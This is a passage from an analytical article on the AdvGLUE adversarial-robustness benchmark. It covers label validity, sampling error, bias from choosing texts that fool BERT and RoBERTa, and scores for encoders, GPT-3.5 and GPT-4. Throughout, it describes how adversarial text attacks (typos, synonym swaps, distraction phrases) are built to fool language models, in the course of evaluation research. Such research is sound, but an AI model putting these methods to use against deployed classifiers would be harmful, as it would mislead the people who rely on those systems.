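P is the average share of annotator pairs who gave a text the same label. P_e is the share that would match if people picked labels at random, using each label as often as the annotators did overall. Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees. Five annotators make ten pairs, so if every text splits them four to one between "positive" and "negative", six of the ten pairs match and P is 0.6. If the two labels are equally common overall, P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.2.

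The checks raised average agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, from 0.26 to 0.52 on SST-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 on MNLI. Wang and colleagues compare the higher figures to the agreement in well-regarded datasets. Some of this rise was inevitable, because the four-out-of-five rule removes every text on which annotators split three to two. The kappa of 0.52 on SST-2 means that annotators were unanimous on roughly two texts for every three on which one of them disagreed.

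Wang and colleagues also report human accuracy of 87% on SST-2 and 89% on MNLI. For each text, they picked one of the five annotators at random and compared that person's answer with the majority's. At least four of the five agreed on every remaining text, so the result was unlikely to fall much below 80%, and it doesn't measure how well new readers would do. The same pool of annotators averaged only 80.4% on unaltered MNLI examples, so the selected texts are in one respect cleaner than the originals.

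The checks preserve the label better than the meaning. In Hugging Face's preview of AdvGLUE's MNLI development examples, one premise reads "mr. rose , and mr. rose ." and the hypothesis is "Tuppence floated into the air." The label "neutral" is correct, but only because any two unrelated sentences are neutral. An attack can therefore destroy the meaning of a neutral pair and still pass. In another example, "You and your friends are not welcome here, said Severn" has become "You and your friendships are not compliment here , affirms Severn". The hypothesis is that Severn said the people were not welcome, and the label is still "entailment". Readers can guess what the premise was supposed to say, but the altered text doesn't entail the hypothesis.

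### Other evidence on machine-made text

Other researchers, like Morris and colleagues, have found that many apparently successful attacks are invalid. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers about individual word replacements, shown either in context or alone. For every attack tested, the workers generally disagreed that the new word preserved the meaning. Taking the top 48 or 50 suggestions from a masked language model, as BERT-ATTACK does, worked badly without also limiting word similarity.

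Better filters may not be enough if the candidate lists are poor. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that only a tiny fraction of the candidate words from embeddings or BERT are real synonyms. Lists from WordNet do contain synonyms, but the attacks ignore which sense of the word the sentence uses. The usual checks on meaning and grammar missed many of the resulting errors.

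The problem remains with current models. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested decision models, which take an instruction and a set of options and return a choice, a judgment or a score instead of text. They attacked one such model, Jev, with TextFooler, SememePSO, SCPN and other methods. This produced 10,093 altered inputs, which they then gave to five other models. To check the labels, they had two more language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answer each altered input without seeing the reference answer. An input passed only if both gave the original answer.

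The share of inputs on which at least one alteration fooled Jev fell from 69.7% to 36.6% after the label check. For OpenJEV, one of the five other models, it fell from 45.4% to 12.8%. The check removed between 42% and 74% of the apparent successes, depending on the model. As in AdvGLUE, misspellings passed the check more often than synonyms. On SST-2 reviews, TextFooler's success rate against Jev fell from 30.6% to 12.2% and SememePSO's from 64.3% to 13.3%, while that of DeepWordBug, which makes typos, fell only from 22.4% to 18.4%.

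The two checking models can also misclassify a validly altered example, and the check then wrongly removes it. The lower figures may therefore understate how often the attacks worked. Even so, a success rate without any label check is a poor measure of how fragile a model is.

### Size and sampling error

Besides its 4,978 test texts, AdvGLUE has 738 development texts, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. If a model with true accuracy p is tested on n texts, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that. The table gives these margins in percentage points for a model whose true accuracy is 50%. It treats the texts as independent and QQP's result as plain accuracy.

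| Task | Test texts | Margin | Development texts | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,420 | ±2.6 | 148 | ±8.1 |
| QQP | 422 | ±4.8 | 78 | ±11.1 |
| MNLI | 1,864 | ±2.3 | 283 | ±5.8 |
| QNLI | 968 | ±3.1 | 148 | ±8.1 |
| RTE | 304 | ±5.6 | 81 | ±10.9 |
| Average of the five | 4,978 | ±1.7 | 738 | ±4.0 |

A single RTE pair in the development set changes the score on that task by 1.2 points and the average by a quarter of a point. Because the set is so small, a model that gets half of its RTE pairs right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 39% to 61%. Many researchers have nevertheless used the development set, because for years it was the only part with public labels. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing service for language models, uses 576 AdvGLUE prompts, the same number as the development set has without its 162 mismatched MNLI pairs.

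The real margins of error are wider, because the texts aren't independent. The 100 MNLI development examples in Hugging Face's preview come from about 50 original pairs. Four of them share a premise and have hypotheses that differ only in how they misspell "want" ("wat", "aant", "wajt" and "wznt"). A model that fails on one will probably fail on the others. If every pair had two variants and a model always got both right or both wrong, the margins would be about 1.4 times as wide. The test set has the same problem. Its 1,262 SST-2 texts, not counting the human-written examples, come from at most about 785 reviews.

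### Working out the score

The AdvGLUE score is a plain average of five task results, so one RTE pair in the test set counts about six times as much as one MNLI pair. Three of the results are simple accuracies. The MNLI result is the average of the accuracies on the matched and mismatched halves. The QQP result is the average of accuracy and F1, which measures how well the model finds pairs of questions that mean the same:

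F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of equivalent pairs that the model labels as equivalent, FP is the number of non-equivalent pairs that it labels as equivalent, and FN is the number of equivalent pairs that it labels as non-equivalent.

The next table shows the calculation of BERT-large's score. It also shows the score a program would get by always choosing the most common label for each task. The label counts for this second score come from Wang and colleagues.

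| Task | BERT-large | Task result | Most common label | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 33.03 | 33.03 | positive, 830 of 1,420 | 58.45 |
| MNLI | 28.72 and 27.05 | 27.89 | entailment, 706 of 1,864 | 37.88 |
| QQP | accuracy 37.91, F1 16.56 | 27.24 | not equivalent, 297 of 422 | 35.19 |
| QNLI | 39.77 | 39.77 | not answered, 574 of 968 | 59.30 |
| RTE | 40.46 | 40.46 | not entailed, 181 of 304 | 59.54 |
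| Average | | 33.68 | | 50.07 |

On QQP, always answering "not equivalent" gives an accuracy of 70.38% but an F1 of 0, because it never identifies an equivalent pair. The average of the two is 35.19. Always answering "equivalent" would score slightly higher, at 37.7, and would raise the overall average to 50.6.

BERT-large thus scores more than 16 points below a program that gives a constant answer without reading the text. ELECTRA-large, at 41.69, also scores below it. Both models are obviously better at processing language than that program, but the test set consists largely of texts selected because similar models got them wrong.

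### The effect of choosing texts that fool BERT and RoBERTa

Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 300 of 1,000 altered texts, with 150 failures in common. On a test made from the first model's failures, that model scores 0% and the other scores 50%. A test made from the second model's failures reverses the scores, so neither test shows that the two are equally robust.

Most of AdvGLUE's test texts were selected or written to fool BERT or RoBERTa models. By Wang and colleagues' counts for each type of attack, 3,218 of the 4,978 texts (65%) come from the word-changing and sentence-rewriting attacks. Each of these had to fool a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a RoBERTa ensemble, so those three surrogates would score zero on them. Adding the 193 texts from ANLI, whose writers were also trying to fool BERT-large or RoBERTa-large, brings the share to 69%.

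Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the BERT-large in the table separately from the surrogate, using a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples. It got between 32% and 46% of the texts right in each of the word-changing and sentence-rewriting categories. Changing the seed therefore corrected many of the surrogate's errors, but accuracy was still worse than guessing.

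Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this kind of selection using 18 pre-trained models and unaltered test examples. They partly fine-tuned one model, trained many simple classifiers on the vectors it produced, and removed the examples that most of these classifiers got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples, and repeated this with each of the other models as the filter. Every model dropped several places in the ranking when it was used as the filter, except the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and none rose. The ranking also varied with the choice of filter, especially with strong filters.

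Phang and colleagues found a comparable result on ANLI. In its second and third rounds, which targeted RoBERTa-large, most of the models they tested did about as well as chance, while RoBERTa-large did clearly worse. They caution that too few datasets of this kind exist for a firm conclusion. They also found that strong filters favour examples whose labels people disagree about. AdvGLUE's four-out-of-five rule guards against that for the texts that went to annotators.

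The same thing happens in *DecisionRobust*. Lan and colleagues chose 141 altered texts, preferring those that fooled more of six models, and tested 30 models on them. Jev, the model they had attacked to make the texts, had the highest accuracy of all 30 on the originals (97.9%) and the lowest on the altered versions (27.0%). The results for the 24 models not used in the selection are the fairer comparison. AdvGLUE does not separate the models it used to choose its texts, such as BERT and RoBERTa, from those it did not.

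To the objection that a model could top their leaderboard just by making different mistakes from the surrogates, Wang and colleagues reply that their examples also fool other kinds of models, and that ELECTRA-large scored even lower than RoBERTa-large. This is good evidence that the texts transfer, but it doesn't show that BERT and RoBERTa would score as low on texts chosen with other models. An AdvGLUE comparison between two models unrelated to the surrogates is therefore easier to interpret than one between RoBERTa and a model such as DeBERTa.

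### Whether the distraction texts went through the same selection

The 1,013 distraction texts, with their added web addresses and phrases like "and true is true", make up another 20% of the test set. Wang and colleagues write that this type did not need their checks. But they also write that every example printed in their paper fools all three surrogates, and several of those examples are distraction texts. They may have chosen to print these because they fooled the surrogates, or they may have kept only distraction texts that did.

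BERT-large's results suggest the second explanation. It averaged 24.16% accuracy on the distraction texts across four tasks, while random guessing would give about 46%, because three of the tasks have only two labels. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* ran a similar test on MNLI without choosing texts that fooled a model. Adding "and true is true" lowered the accuracy of BERT-style models by about 20 points, to around 60%. Phrases with a negation lowered it further, but it's hard to see how unselected distractions could bring a model so far below chance on average. If Wang and colleagues did select them this way, about 85% of the test set was chosen for fooling the surrogates, or 89% with ANLI.

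### What fixed texts miss

An AdvGLUE score is not a substitute for accuracy under a live attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack specifically against it. A model's accuracy under such an attack is an upper bound on its robustness, since a better attacker might lower it further.

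A model's AdvGLUE score can be higher or lower than its accuracy under a live attack. It can be higher because the texts don't target the model being tested, and lower because the test leaves out all the originals for which the attacks found nothing usable. On SST-2, the average attack produced a usable text for only 6.5% of the reviews that the surrogates had classified correctly. So BERT-large's score of 33.68 doesn't mean that a typical small alteration fools it two times out of three.

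A spelling corrector placed in front of BERT might turn "bybble" back into "bubble" and fix many of AdvGLUE's 933 typos, which would raise the score. An attacker who knew about the corrector could switch to synonyms or to misspellings that happen to be other words. The score would not reflect this weakness, because AdvGLUE's texts are set in advance.

The guide also recommends repeating an attack with different limits on how much it may change. The attack should succeed more often as the limit loosens, and the model's accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing when very large changes are allowed. If either doesn't happen, the attack is flawed, and the model may only look robust. AdvGLUE's word-changing attacks have a single limit of 15%, so researchers can't run this check with its texts alone.

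### The release of the test labels

At first, developers had to upload a model to CodaLab, a website that ran it on the hidden test texts and returned a score. According to AdvGLUE's website, the organisers released the annotated texts on 25 January 2024. Copies have spread since then, and the Hugging Face user asun17904 has posted the complete annotated file in *advglue*. The newest entry on the official leaderboard is from July 2022, so every score there predates the release.

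A high AdvGLUE score is weak evidence of robustness if the model's training data includes text from after the benchmark's release, because the model may have memorised the answers. Models trained on earlier data may also have seen the original texts, which come from GLUE's public development sets. A model that has memorised an original's label also has the right answer for the altered version, since the checks kept only texts whose label stayed the same. Running new attacks on new sentences would be a better test of a recent model.

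Wang and colleagues compared each model's average score on ordinary GLUE examples with its average on AdvGLUE, but the two sets are based on different texts. Small changes fool a model most easily when it is already unsure about a text, so AdvGLUE's originals are probably harder than average even before they are altered. The test file includes the ordinary GLUE development examples, and an annotated development set from March 2023 includes the original of each altered text. Researchers can use these pairs to count how often a model gets the original right and the altered version wrong, which separates the effect of the alteration from the difficulty of the text.

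## How models score on AdvGLUE

In 2021, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six large models on GLUE's training data and tested each on GLUE's development sets and AdvGLUE's test set. Five are encoders. The sixth, Google's T5, generates text, so it answers by writing the name of a label instead of using a classifier.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
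| ELECTRA-large | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| T5-large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |

A good score on GLUE, which uses ordinary text, doesn't predict a good score on AdvGLUE. Excluding BERT, the models score within three points of one another on GLUE but up to 19 points apart on AdvGLUE, where they also rank in a different order. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which can range from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order), is −0.1 without BERT and 0.4 with it. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, but a developer can't use GLUE averages to tell which of two good models is more robust.

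Results on single tasks also show that higher accuracy on ordinary examples does not always mean higher accuracy on adversarial ones. Among the models other than BERT, ALBERT has the lowest accuracy on ordinary SST-2 reviews (95.18%) and the highest on the adversarial ones (66.83%). DeBERTa and ELECTRA both get 90.25% of ordinary RTE pairs right, but on AdvGLUE's RTE pairs DeBERTa scores 78.95% and ELECTRA scores 23.03%.

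### Scores by task

A program that always gives the most common label averages 50.07 on AdvGLUE. RoBERTa scores about the same, and the three best models score 7 to 11 points higher.

| Task | Constant answer | ELECTRA | RoBERTa | T5 | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.45 | 58.59 | 58.52 | 60.56 | 66.83 | 57.89 |
| MNLI | 37.88 | 17.42 | 45.20 | 43.71 | 48.00 | 55.41 |
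| QQP | 35.19 | 51.89 | 49.46 | 59.36 | 44.38 | 54.21 |
| QNLI | 59.30 | 57.54 | 52.48 | 57.64 | 63.84 | 57.85 |
| RTE | 59.54 | 23.03 | 45.39 | 62.83 | 73.03 | 78.95 |

DeBERTa ranks first mainly because of its scores on MNLI and RTE, the two entailment tasks. On SST-2 and QNLI, it scores slightly below a constant baseline, which gives the same answer every time. Only ALBERT beats this baseline on every task, and only when QQP is scored by its mixed measure. On accuracy alone, none of the six models exceeds 63.03% on QQP, while the baseline gets 70.38%.

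ELECTRA's low average comes entirely from the entailment tasks. On the other three tasks, it does at least as well as RoBERTa. Its 23.03% on RTE is odd because RTE has only two labels, so reversing all of ELECTRA's answers would give 76.97%, close to DeBERTa's result. To do so badly, ELECTRA would have to share nearly all of the surrogate models' mistakes, yet BERT and RoBERTa, which are the same kinds of model as the surrogates, scored 40% and 45%. A mismatch in label order between the fine-tuned model and the test file would produce the same result, and could also explain ELECTRA's MNLI score, which is about half of what guessing would get.

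This is only a suspicion, and Wang and colleagues treat the score as valid. But if the RTE labels were reversed, correcting them would raise ELECTRA's average from 41.69 to 52.48, above RoBERTa's, even without any correction to MNLI. The reported average is therefore a weak basis for conclusions about ELECTRA's design or pre-training.

### Scores by type of alteration

Wang and colleagues also broke the results down by the source of each text. Each figure below is the model's accuracy averaged over the tasks that include text from that source.

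| Type of text | Test texts | BERT | ELECTRA | RoBERTa | T5 | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (typos) | 933 | 32.0 | 45.1 | 57.2 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 74.9 |
| TextFooler | 431 | 42.0 | 43.1 | 56.5 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 324 | 45.2 | 48.0 | 60.5 | 64.6 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| SememePSO | 496 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 49.8 | 59.8 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| CompAttack | 362 | 33.9 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
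| Rewritten sentences | 672 | 44.9 | 43.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 63.8 | 57.4 |
| Distractions | 1,013 | 24.2 | 33.3 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 49.1 | 47.2 |
| CheckList (negation, time) | 303 | 16.3 | 32.2 | 37.8 | 69.0 | 45.6 | 45.1 |
| StressTest (numbers) | 194 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 23.2 | 39.7 | 52.1 |
| ANLI | 193 | 13.5 | 26.9 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| AdvSQuAD | 57 | 10.5 | 52.6 | 35.1 | 52.6 | 43.9 | 54.4 |

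ALBERT and DeBERTa perform about equally well on the five word-changing attacks, averaging 67.5% and 67.2%, but their scores differ by attack. DeBERTa is seven points better on typos, while ALBERT is about five points better on BERT-ATTACK and SememePSO. BERT does worse on typos than on any other word-changing attack, whereas T5 and DeBERTa do best on typos. A spelling corrector would therefore help BERT much more than DeBERTa.

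Distractions cause more errors than word changes or rewriting in all six models. Random guessing would get about 46% of the distraction texts right, and even the two best models score barely above that. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues kept distraction texts that their surrogate models had misclassified. Still, these texts leave the original sentence intact, and a model only has to ignore "and true is true" or a meaningless link.

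ANLI is the hardest type for most models, and none of them reaches the 33% expected from guessing. BERT and RoBERTa are at a particular disadvantage because ANLI's examples were originally written to fool them. But as with the number problems, a wrong answer may only mean that the question is too hard, and the scores are consistent with that. T5 ties with BERT for last place on numbers but beats every other model by more than 23 points on CheckList's sentences about negation and time. This pattern suggests that the scores reflect a mixture of separate skills rather than a general resistance to altered wording.

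These texts have a modest effect on the overall score. ANLI and the number problems make up about a fifth of the MNLI texts, and leaving them out would raise DeBERTa's MNLI result from 55% to roughly 60% and its average by about one point. The AdvSQuAD row deserves even less weight because it has only 57 texts and the correct label for all of them is "not answered", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%.

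### Possible reasons for the differences

The six models differ in size, architecture and pre-training. T5-large is the biggest, with about 770 million parameters. ALBERT-xxlarge has only about 235 million because all its layers share one set of parameters, but its vectors are four times as long as those of BERT-large, so running it takes more computation than the parameter count suggests. DeBERTa keeps separate vectors for a word's content and its position and uses both when computing attention. In pre-training, ELECTRA learned to detect replaced words, and T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text.

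Neither the number of parameters nor the amount of pre-training text explains the ranking. ALBERT beats T5 with less than a third of the parameters. DeBERTa scores higher than both RoBERTa and ELECTRA, although *DeBERTa* (2020) reports pre-training it on 78 gigabytes of text, about half of the 160 gigabytes used for the other two.

BERT and RoBERTa come closest to a controlled comparison. They have nearly the same architecture and size, and both resemble the surrogates, so the choice of test texts puts both at a disadvantage. RoBERTa had much more pre-training and scores 16.5 points higher. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the two differently, with settings that work out to about 6,100 updates for BERT and 61,400 for RoBERTa on MNLI, so the gap could come from pre-training or fine-tuning.

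*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) continued BERT-base's ordinary pre-training for another 100,000 steps, with no other change, and found only a limited gain on AdvGLUE. RoBERTa's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from extra steps alone, though more varied training text could still contribute.

*GLUE-X* (2022) tested how well models handle text from sources they did not train on. Large versions of T5 and RoBERTa lost less accuracy than the base versions, but the kind of model seemed to matter more than its size. It is unknown whether this also holds for adversarial text. Testing it would require models that differ in only one respect and are fine-tuned in the same way.

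### The leaderboard to July 2022

Only two later models appear on AdvGLUE's leaderboard. In March 2022, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University submitted CreAT, a DeBERTa-large with additional adversarial pre-training. It scored 62.49, beating the original DeBERTa by 1.6 points, a difference about the size of the sampling error. In July 2022, a model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA) took first place with 65.45. The leaderboard lists it as "TBD-name", and no published paper appears to report the score.

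*DecodingTrust* (2023), a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose first author, Boxin Wang, also led the work on AdvGLUE, includes task results for the leaderboard's best model, which at that time was CASIA's. It gives the model an average of 65.77 instead of the official 65.45, but only because it counts the two halves of MNLI as separate tasks. The results match the official score if the model's F1 on QQP was about 57, which is plausible given T5's 55.68.

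The CASIA model's largest gain over DeBERTa was on QQP, where accuracy rose from 60.4% to 69.7%. It gained about six points each on MNLI and QNLI. On SST-2 it reached only 59.1%, which, allowing for sampling error, is still no better than calling every review positive. Even its QQP accuracy is slightly lower than it would be from always giving the most common answer. It isn't clear from these figures what the team changed.

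### Newer encoders

ModernBERT is the best-known recent successor to BERT. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it as an encoder trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or word pieces) of mostly English text and code, several hundred times as much as BERT had. In the results listed in *ModernELECTRA* (2026), ModernBERT-base averages 91.7% accuracy on ordinary text from the five GLUE tasks used in AdvGLUE. This matches RoBERTa-large, which has more than twice as many parameters.

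ModernBERT seems to have no published AdvGLUE score, and its GLUE results can't substitute for one. The closest evidence comes from a different task, detecting text written by AI. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) fine-tuned ModernBERT on original and altered texts, then attacked it with new alterations. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the detector caught 59% of AI texts under a mixture of character changes and 53% under a mixture of word changes. ModernBERT can therefore still be fragile after training on altered text, but these figures aren't comparable to an AdvGLUE score. *IM-BERT* (2025) does report AdvGLUE results, but for a modified BERT, which averaged 5.4 points more than a closely matched version.

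### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Researchers can test generative models on AdvGLUE without fine-tuning them, by describing the task in a prompt, adding the text and reading the model's answer. This is called zero-shot testing. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested the version of ChatGPT available on 13 February 2023 this way. It used 576 texts from the development set because the test set was still hidden.

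The figures reported as "attack success rate" are the share of altered texts that a model got wrong, whether or not it classified the originals correctly. ChatGPT's error rates were 39.9% on SST-2, 18.0% on QQP, 32.2% on MNLI, 34.5% on QNLI and 24.7% on RTE, which gives an average accuracy of 70.1%. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate of the ten models on every task.

DeBERTa-large averaged only 44.4% in the same comparison, far below its 60.86 on the official test, probably mainly because it too wasn't fine-tuned on each task. For the entailment tasks, Wang, Hu and colleagues used a version trained on other sentence pairs. The comparison therefore shows that ChatGPT is much better than DeBERTa at tasks they haven't been fine-tuned for, but it gives little evidence of how an ordinary fine-tuned DeBERTa would compare.

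Some of the other results don't measure robustness. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, have identical error rates on all five tasks. A program that always answered "positive" on SST-2, "equivalent" on QQP, and "entailment" on QNLI and RTE would have the same error rates on those four tasks. Both models probably gave the same answer to every example in a task. An encoder with a classifier can also predict one label for every input, but fine-tuning usually prevents that.

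*DecodingTrust* used the full test set in 2023, before that set was public, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can't have learned the answers from the released file. It tested three prompts, and the table shows each GPT model's results with its best prompt. Accuracy on ordinary text comes first and accuracy on AdvGLUE second.

| Task | CASIA model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.0 → 59.1 | 84.2 → 62.6 | 88.0 → 75.1 |
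| QQP | 89.0 → 69.7 | 85.4 → 82.0 | 92.2 → 88.9 |
| MNLI, matched | 91.8 → 64.0 | 68.1 → 57.7 | 83.3 → 70.2 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 91.7 → 57.9 | 72.9 → 53.0 | 84.5 → 69.8 |
| QNLI | 95.8 → 64.0 | 78.3 → 67.0 | 85.3 → 78.1 |
| RTE | 91.7 → 79.9 | 85.9 → 81.9 | 96.7 → 88.5 |
| Average of the six rows | 92.7 → 65.8 | 79.1 → 67.4 | 88.3 → 78.4 |

GPT-3.5 scored 13.5 points lower than the CASIA model on clean text but slightly higher on AdvGLUE. GPT-4 scored 12.6 points higher than the CASIA model on AdvGLUE despite a lower clean average. Accuracy dropped by 11.8 points for GPT-3.5 and 9.9 for GPT-4, compared with 26.9 for the CASIA model, but this overstates the difference in robustness because the selection of test texts puts encoders at a disadvantage. *DecodingTrust* also measured the GPT models' clean accuracy on the originals of the AdvGLUE texts, while the CASIA figures appear to be ordinary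 GLUE results, which probably come from easier texts.

The wording of the prompt had little effect on the average scores, and *DecodingTrust* concludes that it doesn't significantly influence robustness. On individual tasks, though, it can have a large effect. A more detailed task description lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 82.0% to 56.2% on adversarial QQP and from 85.4% to 61.1% on ordinary QQP. With the better prompt, the adversarial alterations lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. Changing the prompt can therefore affect accuracy several times as much as the attacks do, so small differences between prompted models on AdvGLUE aren't meaningful unless the testers tried several prompts.

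A prompted model can also give an answer that isn't on the list. GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that a sentence was jumbled or unclear, and GPT-4 sometimes called a review neutral. *DecodingTrust* tracked these answers separately. They made up 2.1% of GPT-3.5's answers on AdvGLUE with the prompt in the table, and 9.8% with a prompt that warned of typos and other tampering. Telling a user that a sentence is garbled may be more useful than guessing, but it earns no credit on the benchmark.

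GPT-4 handled typos much better than other changes, failing on 9.4% of TextBugger's texts and 20% to 25% of those from the other word-changing attacks. It failed on 37% of StressTest's distractions, so phrases like "and true is true" still caused errors in a far more capable model. On the human-written texts, GPT-4 failed much less often than GPT-3.5, with rates of 37% versus 61% on ANLI and 12% versus 42% on CheckList. This would be expected if those texts mainly test ability.

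### New texts made with generative models

Most of AdvGLUE's texts target weaknesses of encoders, so *DecodingTrust* also built AdvGLUE++ from attacks on Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, three generative models descended from Meta's LLaMA. The source sentences came from the same GLUE development sets as AdvGLUE's, and the attacks were again five word-changing programs, with SemAttack replacing CompAttack. Generative models have no classifier scores to lower, so the attacks used the probability that the model gives to each possible label as the continuation of the prompt.

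GPT-4's average accuracy was 78.2% on AdvGLUE, compared with 55.6% on the texts made with Alpaca, 59.0% on those made with Vicuna and 63.3% on those made with StableVicuna. GPT-3.5 scored 67.4% on AdvGLUE and between 49.2% and 59.7% on the other three sets. Because AdvGLUE also contains distractions and human-written texts, it is fairer to compare only the texts with word changes. On these, GPT-4's failure rate was 20% for AdvGLUE and between 35% and 47% for the other three sets.

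The increase fits the earlier evidence that a model looks more robust on texts chosen with very different models. But AdvGLUE++ may also contain more wrong labels. *DecodingTrust* mentions no human check like AdvGLUE's, and the QQP results look suspicious. On Alpaca's QQP texts, GPT-4's accuracy was 23% and GPT-3.5's was 25%, although both had been above 80% on AdvGLUE. When the answers of two models of different ability both differ from the labels about three-quarters of the time, the labels are often more likely to be wrong, since swapping one word can easily give two questions different meanings. AdvGLUE++ is good evidence that AdvGLUE overstated GPT-4's robustness, but it probably makes the overstatement look larger than it was.

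### Compressed models on AdvGLUE++

In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) later used AdvGLUE++ to test whether compressing a generative model affects its robustness. They compressed LLaMA-2 and Qwen-2.5 models by low-rank factorisation, which replaces an n × m weight matrix with two thinner matrices that have r(n + m) numbers in total, where r is small. They then measured the drop in accuracy from GLUE to AdvGLUE++ on SST-2, QQP and MNLI.

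The uncompressed Qwen-2.5 7B lost 21.9 points on SST-2, 63.4 on QQP and 23.7 on MNLI. After strong compression, it lost almost nothing on SST-2 and QQP and 2.3 points on MNLI. Asante and colleagues conclude that compression generally improves robustness. They suggest it does so by removing the smallest singular values of each weight matrix, which correspond to the input directions the matrix responds to most weakly. This reduces the ratio of the largest to the smallest remaining value, which on their account makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input.

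A model's drop in accuracy can also shrink because the model has become worse at the task. A model that scores 95% on clean text and 73% on adversarial text loses 22 points, while one that guesses on both loses none. Asante and colleagues report the drops without the clean accuracies, so readers can't tell a robust model from one that is guessing. Three of the compressed LLaMA-2 models even did slightly better on adversarial text than on clean text for one task, as a guessing model sometimes would. On a separate test of judging whether actions were morally wrong, one compression method cut LLaMA-2 13B's accuracy from 52.9% to 12.8%, where guessing would give about 50%. Such a model has lost much of its ability to answer, so its small drops on AdvGLUE++ are poor evidence of robustness.

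*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (January 2025) left generative models out of its tests of defences for a similar reason. It found that they did worse than encoders on ordinary classification, which would make a low attack success rate misleading. This may not hold for newer models.

Asante and colleagues also examined where in LLaMA-2 the altered words have the most effect. For each layer, they estimated how strongly its output influences the loss, with the clean text and with the altered text. The difference was largest at the embeddings in all eight models they compared, including versions fine-tuned on mathematics or programming. This makes sense for attacks that replace single words, because replacing a word changes its embedding before it affects any later layer.

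### Current generative models

The leading generative models of 2026 appear to have no published AdvGLUE scores, and a new score would be hard to interpret now that the test answers are public. Lan and colleagues' DecisionRobust is better evidence about recent models because it uses freshly altered texts. Its results suggest that these models still have the weakness found in the encoders that AdvGLUE was built to test.

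## Whether overfitting in fine-tuning explains the weakness

Overfitting, at least in its simplest form, can't explain why fine-tuned encoders are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, though it is a common explanation. BERT-base classified 89.4% of SNLI's test pairs correctly before TextFooler cut its accuracy to 4.0%. Those pairs were new to the model, so it must have learned patterns that hold beyond its training set. Even if it got every training pair right, its training accuracy would be only 10.6 points higher than its test accuracy, while the attack lowered its accuracy by 85.4 points.

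High test accuracy doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting, though. An attack searches for wording that ordinary writers rarely produce. Memorising training examples could distort a model's answers on such wording without affecting its answers on ordinary text. Test accuracy would not reveal this, so researchers have to measure accuracy under attack throughout training.

The word "overfitting" also covers at least four different claims, which need different tests:

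| Claim | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation: the model learns accidental patterns in its training examples | The gap between training and held-out loss, and accuracy under attack, for different numbers of epochs and training examples | Accuracy under attack holds steady or rises as the gap widens |
| Shortcuts: the model relies on surface features that predict the label | Accuracy on texts where the shortcut gives the wrong answer | Models that avoid the shortcut are just as easy to fool |
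| Forgetting: fine-tuning damages features learned in pre-training | Results on the same language tests before and after fine-tuning, and accuracy under attack | Models that lose little are just as easy to fool |
| Overfitting to perturbations: adversarial training protects only against the perturbations it used | Loss on perturbed training and held-out inputs, and the success of other kinds of attack | Both losses fall together, and the protection extends to other attacks |

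These claims can lead to opposite advice. If memorisation or forgetting is the problem, shorter fine-tuning should help. If shortcuts are the problem, longer fine-tuning may help, because the examples that contradict a shortcut are rare and take longer to learn.

Overfitting to perturbations can't explain why an ordinary fine-tuned model is weak, because ordinary fine-tuning uses no perturbations. It could explain why adversarial training sometimes helps less than expected. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024), BERT's robustness rose quickly during adversarial training but fell slightly after 30 epochs on IMDB reviews. Other researchers have measured robust overfitting in encoders directly. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training against word changes often gave little protection against inserted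 content and sometimes made models more vulnerable to it.

### Memorising the training set

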